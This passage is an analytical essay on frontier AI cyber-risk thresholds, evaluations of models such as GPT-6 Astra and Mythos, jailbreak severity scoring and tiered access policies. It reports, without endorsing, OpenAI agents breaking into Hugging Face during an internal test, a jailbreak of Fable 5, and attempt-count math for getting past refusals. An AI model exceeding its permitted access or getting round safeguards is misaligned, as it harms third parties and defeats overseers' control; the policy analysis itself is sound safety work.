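OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the Critical level in slightly weaker terms. It says a model at this level can work "without a person guiding each step", and it doesn't mention severity. A model that needed occasional advice from an expert would fit this summary but not the formal definition.

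### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, has only one cyber level. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold to flag that a model might reach the level before its next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the level. If they think it is still distant and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert was too cautious, but it leaves a lot to the company's discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, similarly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

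Google measures the harm a model adds against a world without generative AI, so better models from competitors shouldn't lower the level a Google model reaches. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider what other public models offer. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. Anthropic used much the same argument about Fable 5 in June.

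Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattacks. A model that made it much easier to attack small hospitals could therefore do considerable damage and still fall below Google's only cyber level.

Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), currently has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and for automated research. The Forum's table for January 2026 lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic that mentions the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains, but Anthropic rewrote the policy eleven days after the Forum published its report.

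The company's August risk report also leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. The policy does reserve "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the stability of global systems.

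Anthropic takes a different position elsewhere. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyberattacks among four kinds of catastrophic risk that new laws should address. The framework it publishes to comply with a California law also covers cyberattacks and sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

Anthropic has restricted models even without a cyber threshold. In April, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and the policy's record of changes suggests that no cyber threshold was in force then either. But without one in the main policy, outsiders can't use that policy to check such a decision or predict what Anthropic will do with its next model.

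### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber risk, and it assessed later models up to GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This finding was weaker than a conclusion that Astra had reached that level, but it led OpenAI to tighten security immediately. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model with added safeguards.

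OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired CVE-Bench and another test it had used to assess the High level, because its models now scored too well for the tests to be of much help. Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, but some of this may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. The perfect score therefore doesn't prove that Astra could exploit all 41 assigned flaws.

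OpenAI therefore built the replacement test of 20 newer browser-engine flaws. Astra's success on them shows that it doesn't depend on memory, but exploiting published flaws can't satisfy the zero-day condition. The two unreported flaws that Astra found and used during the test are much more relevant to that condition, although OpenAI hadn't designed the test to measure discovery.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 targets, including programs that read common file formats and programs that run other people's code. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI modelled the targets on components of its own systems. Other protections surround those components in the real systems, so breaking into a target is easier than breaking into a complete system.

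The strongest evidence comes from two long trials on real products, a browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, working copies of the software, ordinary research tools and a goal. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the search.

Astra found several new flaws in the browser, and after 29 hours it had an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to do this, but according to the system card, it found several and needed only one.

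These trials are evidence that Astra meets the conditions on novelty, working exploits and human help. Asking Astra to adapt the browser exploit was a small intervention, but it included no technical advice. The evidence for "many" systems is weaker, since it covers only two products and the card doesn't break down the new flaws by severity.

Tests by the outside company Irregular cover more products. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

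Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's own trials. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and they may have given Astra different amounts of time. Outsiders can't tell without the product names. OpenAI is withholding the names from its trials because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but readers have to trust the company on the most important evidence.

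OpenAI also had to rely more on judgement for cybersecurity than for biology. The same card gives numerical guide marks for its biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It gives none for the cyber tests. A fixed mark would have been easier to check, although ExploitBench shows how a model can pass one partly from memory.

On balance, Critical was a reasonable label for Astra. A model that can break into a current browser and an operating system in under two days each can probably do the same to other products. Waiting until it had broken into many of them would have delayed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI also describes its test results as a lower limit on the model's abilities, because better tools or more time might reveal others.

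Later models have kept improving, though GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra in AISI's test on a harder simulated network, so it presumably belongs at the same level. OpenAI has also launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models are harder to compare because the company's main policy had no cyber level. In April, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, so it might have met OpenAI's definition months before GPT-6 Astra did.

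### Three imagined models

The definitions are easiest to test on hypothetical models that have only one of the relevant abilities. A "patch exploiter" can exploit any flaw within an hour of its publication but never finds a new one. A "bug finder" discovers thousands of minor new flaws but can't exploit any of them. A "lucky finder" discovers one catastrophic flaw in software that almost everyone uses. The table gives a plausible reading of which levels each would reach.

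| Imagined model | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch exploiter | Yes | No | Probably | Very large |
| Bug finder | Probably not | No | Probably not | Small on its own |
| Lucky finder | Only if it can also exploit the flaw | No | Possibly | Very large if an attacker gets the flaw first |

None of them reaches OpenAI's Critical level, although two could do enormous damage.

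The patch exploiter is the clearest mismatch. VulnCheck's count of CVE entries for 2026 averages about 316 a day, and attackers exploit roughly 1.4% of published flaws, or four or five of each day's entries. If the patch exploiter raised that share to 10%, attackers would exploit about 32 a day. They could also start before almost anyone had installed the fixes. Even the organisation in the earlier example that updates all its machines in 11 days would have nearly all of them exposed at that point.

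The patch exploiter would reach High because it removes the work of writing exploits, which has been a bottleneck for attackers. It would fail the zero-day condition for Critical, and using published flaws is not really a new strategy. It would also miss Amazon's threshold and Meta's Cyber 2, which both require new flaws. But it would probably reach Critical, the top level of Microsoft's scale, since a low-skilled attacker could use it to exploit major flaws.

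Novel vulnerabilities arguably warrant more concern than known ones. Organisations can protect themselves from exploits for already patched flaws by updating faster, but they can't install a fix for a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. This argument is strongest for software that updates itself within hours, and much weaker for hospitals and factories that update late or never.

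The low level seems about right for the bug finder. Most of the immediate burden from its thousands of discoveries would fall on maintainers, who would have to read the reports, even if the number made an alarming headline. The high level refers to discovery together with exploitation, so a model that can only discover flaws probably falls short of it.

The bug finder is more dangerous if an attacker combines it with the patch exploiter. The bug finder could describe new flaws, and the patch exploiter might be able to write exploits from those descriptions. Together they would come much closer to Critical than either does alone, especially if several minor flaws added up to a serious attack. OpenAI's definition allows for a model with tools, and those tools could include another model. But a developer normally tests its own models, while an attacker can combine models from different companies.

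The lucky finder does not meet the Critical threshold because one flaw isn't "many". Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, shows how much harm one flaw can do. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic uses it to show why timing matters, because an attacker would have gained a lot by finding Log4Shell before its disclosure but would gain nothing by finding it today.

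A capability level describes what a model can do repeatedly, so a single discovery doesn't necessarily justify a higher level. Fixing the flaw is more urgent than raising the level. But testers could easily underestimate a model that rarely finds serious flaws. Suppose each search has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a catastrophic flaw. A developer that runs 100 searches before release has about a 90% chance of finding none. If users then run 5,000 searches, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

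The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a real case that partly resembles the lucky finder. A weakness in the mathematics can threaten a huge number of systems even if the model hasn't exploited any of them. The zero-day route to Critical requires working exploits in many systems, so it wouldn't cover the discovery itself. An attack that used the weakness might qualify as a new strategy, but by then the model would already have made the dangerous discovery.

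## Matching restrictions to severity

A model that crosses a capability threshold needs some restriction, and its developer has to decide which one, for which users and for which tasks. Arguments about that decision are often confused because people use "severity" to mean four different things.

### Four things called severity

The severity of a flaw is the harm someone could do with it. For the missing check in the hypothetical photo viewer, the worst case is that a stranger could use a picture to take over the victim's computer. The severity of a demonstrated exploit is how far an actual attack gets, which may be no further than a crash. The severity of a model's ability is the harm the model could do repeatedly, which levels such as OpenAI's Critical are meant to describe. People also rate the severity of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should have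 blocked.

A single incident can rate high on the model's capability but low on the severity of the flaws it finds and of the jailbreak. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, the underlying model was one of the most capable in the world. According to Anthropic, however, both the jailbreak and the flaws the model identified were minor, and small models could write the same exploit code. An official who was alarmed by the model and a company that played down the jailbreak could both have been right.

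Each kind of severity also matters for a different decision. The severity of a flaw, and of any exploit for it, should determine how quickly people fix it. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainers' rating of a flaw, but it applies its seven-day deadline to any flaw attackers are already using, whatever the rating. A model's ability should determine whether to restrict the model, and a jailbreak's severity should determine whether to change the safeguards. A critical flaw is not in itself a reason to restrict the model that found it, since a weaker model might have found it too.

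### From monitoring to no release

The table lists the main restrictions, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Restriction | What it means for users | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | They can do anything, but the developer keeps records and looks for misuse | Anthropic's 30-day records for its Mythos-class models |
| Blocking | The model or a filter refuses some tasks | OpenAI's filters on GPT-5.5 |
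| Handover | A weaker model answers the blocked requests | Fable 5 and its successors |
| Trusted access | Vetted users can do work that the filters block for others | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
| Partners only | Only organisations that the developer has chosen can use the model | Mythos Preview |
| No release | Nobody outside the company can use the model | The models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing when they found the cryptographic weaknesses |

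Monitoring can reveal attacks spread over many requests, which is one reason Anthropic gives for keeping the records. But it often detects them only after the fact, when the attacker may already have the exploit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a filter with two stages. A small program reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic deliberately sets the filter to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. Handing a request to an older model restricts the stronger model as much as a refusal would, but the user still gets an answer.

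A model may do harm even if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. They spent about two and a half days inside its systems and took thousands of actions, according to Aspen Digital. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to secure the environment, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

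### Mythos, Fable and Astra

Before June, only about 200 organisations could use Mythos, SC Media reports. They came from more than a dozen countries, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic had said it hoped to offer everyone Mythos's level of ability once it had strong enough safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that handed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got the same model without those filters, under the name Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, so the model itself was no less dangerous, but Anthropic's judgement of its safeguards had changed. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

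Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues the two-version approach, offering Fable to all users and inviting organisations to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless, but the 60% figure alone isn't enough to confirm that.

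OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, releasing it broadly despite rating it Critical. It gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which had no formal cyber rating under its main policy, only to partners, while OpenAI released a model with its highest rating to the public. This difference is reasonable if developers base restrictions on the danger that remains after safeguards, rather than on ability alone, but that approach depends heavily on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have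 a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be much lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, but the example shows why developers don't rely on a model's refusals alone.

### Why anyone can now search source code

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It classified finding flaws as low risk if other widely available models could also find them, and as high risk otherwise. Fable 5 was supposed to refuse the high-risk work, and the safety margin also blocked much of the low-risk work.

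Anthropic changed this rule with Opus 5, and then with Fable 5.1 in September. Any user may now ask these models to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1's filters still block users from using it to search compiled programs for flaws or to build exploits. Anthropic treats compiled programs differently because attackers often don't have the source code, whereas developers checking their own programs do.

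Results in the September card help explain why Anthropic could make the change. In the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5. But it gained full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. Since the public could already search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, blocking the same searches in Fable 5.1 would have withheld little. Mythos 5.1's advantage was in exploitation, which Anthropic still restricts.

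The test, however, used about 830 entry points where Anthropic already knew of an input that caused a crash, which probably explains most of the apparent rise from 9% in April. Models that do equally well on such targets may differ on flaws that are harder to find. The gap in discovery may also be widening. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox. Pogorelec also reports that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found for one security firm were missed by every other leading model the firm tried. If Fable 5.2 can search as well as Mythos 5.2, opening it to everyone helps attackers more than the same policy did in September.

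The distinction between source code and compiled programs is also rough. Attackers can download the source code of Linux, OpenSSL or curl as easily as anyone, while the SLYP project examined compiled Windows programs and reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the permitted use as finding flaws "in your own source code", but a filter usually can't tell who owns the code.

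The policy therefore relies on exploit-building being the harder step. Fable 5.1 may write an input that demonstrates a flaw, and it did so in some tests by the security company Gray Swan, but it produced no working exploits. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for published flaws, and Fable 5.1 never produced a complete one on its own. In four sessions the testers got an exploit, each time because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects such models would do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little, but this is an expectation rather than a test result.

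The change probably helps defenders more than attackers when people search code they maintain, because they can fix what they find. It helps defenders less when strangers search open-source projects and send the volunteer maintainers more reports than they can handle.

### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and officials had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

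Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to sort it.
- Breadth is how many different tasks or targets the jailbreak works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
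- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If there is no capability gain, they stop at CJS-0. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the gain was close to zero, so the jailbreak would be at or near the bottom of the scale.

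Adding the scores can hide important differences. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that gives experts powerful help on many tasks, but is very hard to use, might score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A public trick that gives novices slight help on a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8. The public trick is already doing whatever harm it can, while the secret one could become a disaster if it leaked or someone made it easier to use. Assessors can raise the level in such cases. Anthropic lists some reasons to do so, such as a jailbreak that produces a novel, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works.

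The scale would also be more useful if each level had an agreed response. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to disrupt power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is less specific about the middle of the scale, where companies and governments are most likely to disagree. In September it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether testers had found a high-severity one. OpenAI says it is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

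### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October. The table shows the main work that each is for.

| Work | Who can use Claude for it |
|---|---|
| Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, searching source code | Any user |
| Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins | Defense Access, open to organisations and individuals |
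| Building exploits, attacking systems with their owner's permission to test them | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation |
| Similar tests of power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people in an organisation |
| Extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks | Nobody |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team applications. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and is moving Glasswing members to that level without a new review. It may refuse organisations whose identity it can't confirm, those in countries where someone could force them to hand over access, and those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

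The identity checks matter because a model can't reliably tell who is asking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it can't verify. An attacker could still steal an approved user's login, so Red Team Access requires company-controlled devices and background checks, among other things.

Some customers can benefit from the model without being able to give it any instruction they like. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which looks for flaws and suggests fixes. A security firm can also get approval to use Claude for its clients, who receive a finished report without using the model themselves.

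### The executive order and later proposals

The US government has also become involved in release decisions. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for companies to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the government took the much blunter step of imposing the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In late June, according to Aspen Digital, OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models until CAISI had tested them.

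Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance the state of the art and to their safeguards. Testing both is important because officials who saw only Mythos, the unrestricted model, would learn how dangerous it was but not whether Fable was safe.

Members of Congress proposed stronger powers on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so if a model could cause catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. These powers could help in an emergency, but shutting down a model also takes it away from defenders and doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

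The executive order also created a clearinghouse, which the administration launched in July as Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities. If it helps maintainers fix flaws faster, developers could safely shorten a model's restricted period. However, Aspen Digital notes that it is unclear how the clearinghouse will help organisations that can't afford to fix the flaws it tells them about.

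### The argument for graded restrictions

One reason to grade restrictions is that a model's tasks differ in how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Repairing a known flaw helps almost only defenders, writing ransomware helps almost only criminals, and building an exploit can help either, depending on who does it and whether they have permission.

The next premise is that heavier restrictions hinder legitimate users more. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that people who complained about Fable 5's filters were wrong to compare it with an unrestricted Mythos, which Anthropic would not have released. The filters sent about 5% of a typical user's requests to Opus 4.8, but without them, he argues, users would have had Opus 4.8 for everything. This is a good argument for most programmers but a weaker one for a security tester, whose requests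 may nearly all trigger the filters.

The argument also assumes that developers can separate dangerous tasks and users from the rest well enough. If they can, they should use the lightest restriction that keeps the added harm acceptable, and apply it only to the dangerous tasks and users. They should also review the restriction regularly, because the added harm changes as users install fixes and other models gain the same abilities.

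Applied to the abilities that the tests have measured, this reasoning suggests something like the following.

| What the model can do | Restriction that seems to fit |
|---|---|
| Crash old versions of programs that few people still use | Monitoring |
| Find flaws in source code that other public models can also find | Monitoring |
| Turn new patches into exploits within hours | Trusted access |
| Find and exploit novel flaws in hardened targets | Partners only, then trusted access once the safeguards have held up in tests |
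| Find weaknesses that will take years to remove, as in widely used cryptography | No release unless safeguards reliably prevent others from repeating the discovery |

Exploits for newly patched flaws need fairly heavy restrictions even though the flaws are public. The imagined "patch exploiter" could do enormous harm without reaching OpenAI's Critical level, so a developer who based restrictions on that level alone could overlook the danger.

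The argument is least precise about how much harm is acceptable. Neither the companies nor the government has given a figure, so two developers could agree with every premise and still choose different restrictions for the same model.

### Sorting by novelty, activity, user or target

Developers need a way to sort requests before they can apply graded restrictions. Novelty is relevant because defenders can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported, but it is hard to judge from a request. Someone who asks a model to check a program doesn't know whether it will find a new flaw, a catalogued one or nothing, and a filter can't predict this either. Fable 5's original rule had a similar problem, because the filter had to predict whether other models could find a flaw that nobody had yet found. Software could compare the model's answer with the CVE catalogue, but the catalogue lags behind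 public fixes and omits reports that are still secret. Novelty is more useful after the search, for deciding whom to tell and how long to keep the details private.

The type of activity is easier to recognise from a request, and a rule against building exploits covers both known and novel flaws. Its main drawback is that defenders do some of the same work as attackers. Suppose 1,000 of a million cybersecurity requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others will stop 990 malicious requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

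Vetting users can restore those defenders' access, but it takes time. In a break-in like Hugging Face's, where the intruders were inside for two and a half days, a company that applied for Defense Access on the first day might wait most of that time for approval. Companies can apply in advance, but those with no security staff are the least likely to think of it.

Vetting also tends to favour large firms. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for a year. A small testing firm can qualify with two certified testers and proof of recent work, but an independent researcher can't get that level. Anthropic has reasons to be strict, since it can check a company's controls more easily than an individual's. Claude Security and approved security firms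 offset some of the disadvantage for small organisations that can afford them.

It is sensible to be more cautious about some targets than others, because a successful attack on a power grid could do far more harm than one on a games website. Anthropic treats security tests of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems as high risk for this reason. But many targets share the same software. An exploit for a common logging component like the one behind Log4Shell could work against a hospital or a games website, and the person asking for it needn't mention either. Rules based on the target therefore work best for specialised equipment.

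Basing restrictions first on the activity seems best, with vetting to give defenders access and stricter rules for the most critical targets. Anthropic's current system is close to this.

### Models outside the system

None of these rules bind someone who uses an open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, and the best open-weight models are only about six or seven months behind the leading closed ones. Aspen Digital argues that the government should concentrate on giving defenders capable models and the training to use them, rather than on restricting access.

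Restrictions on closed models can still give developers those months to fix flaws. How much the extra time helps depends on how many flaws they fix. It helps a company like Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of flaws in a single release, more than it helps open-source projects with a long backlog of reports.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't monitor their use, hand their requests to a weaker model or withdraw their access. The developer could give defenders the model some months before everyone else, but it can't undo the public release.

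The spread of open-weight models also weakens the case for the remaining restrictions. Anthropic opened source-code searches to everyone partly because other public models could already do them. There is still reason to restrict exploit-building, even though GLM-5.3 can now write exploits for Firefox from public fixes. A finished exploit helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than a list of flaws does, and the restriction still has some effect while closed models are faster and more reliable than open-weight ones. If that advantage disappears, blocking exploit-building in closed models will mostly inconvenience defenders.
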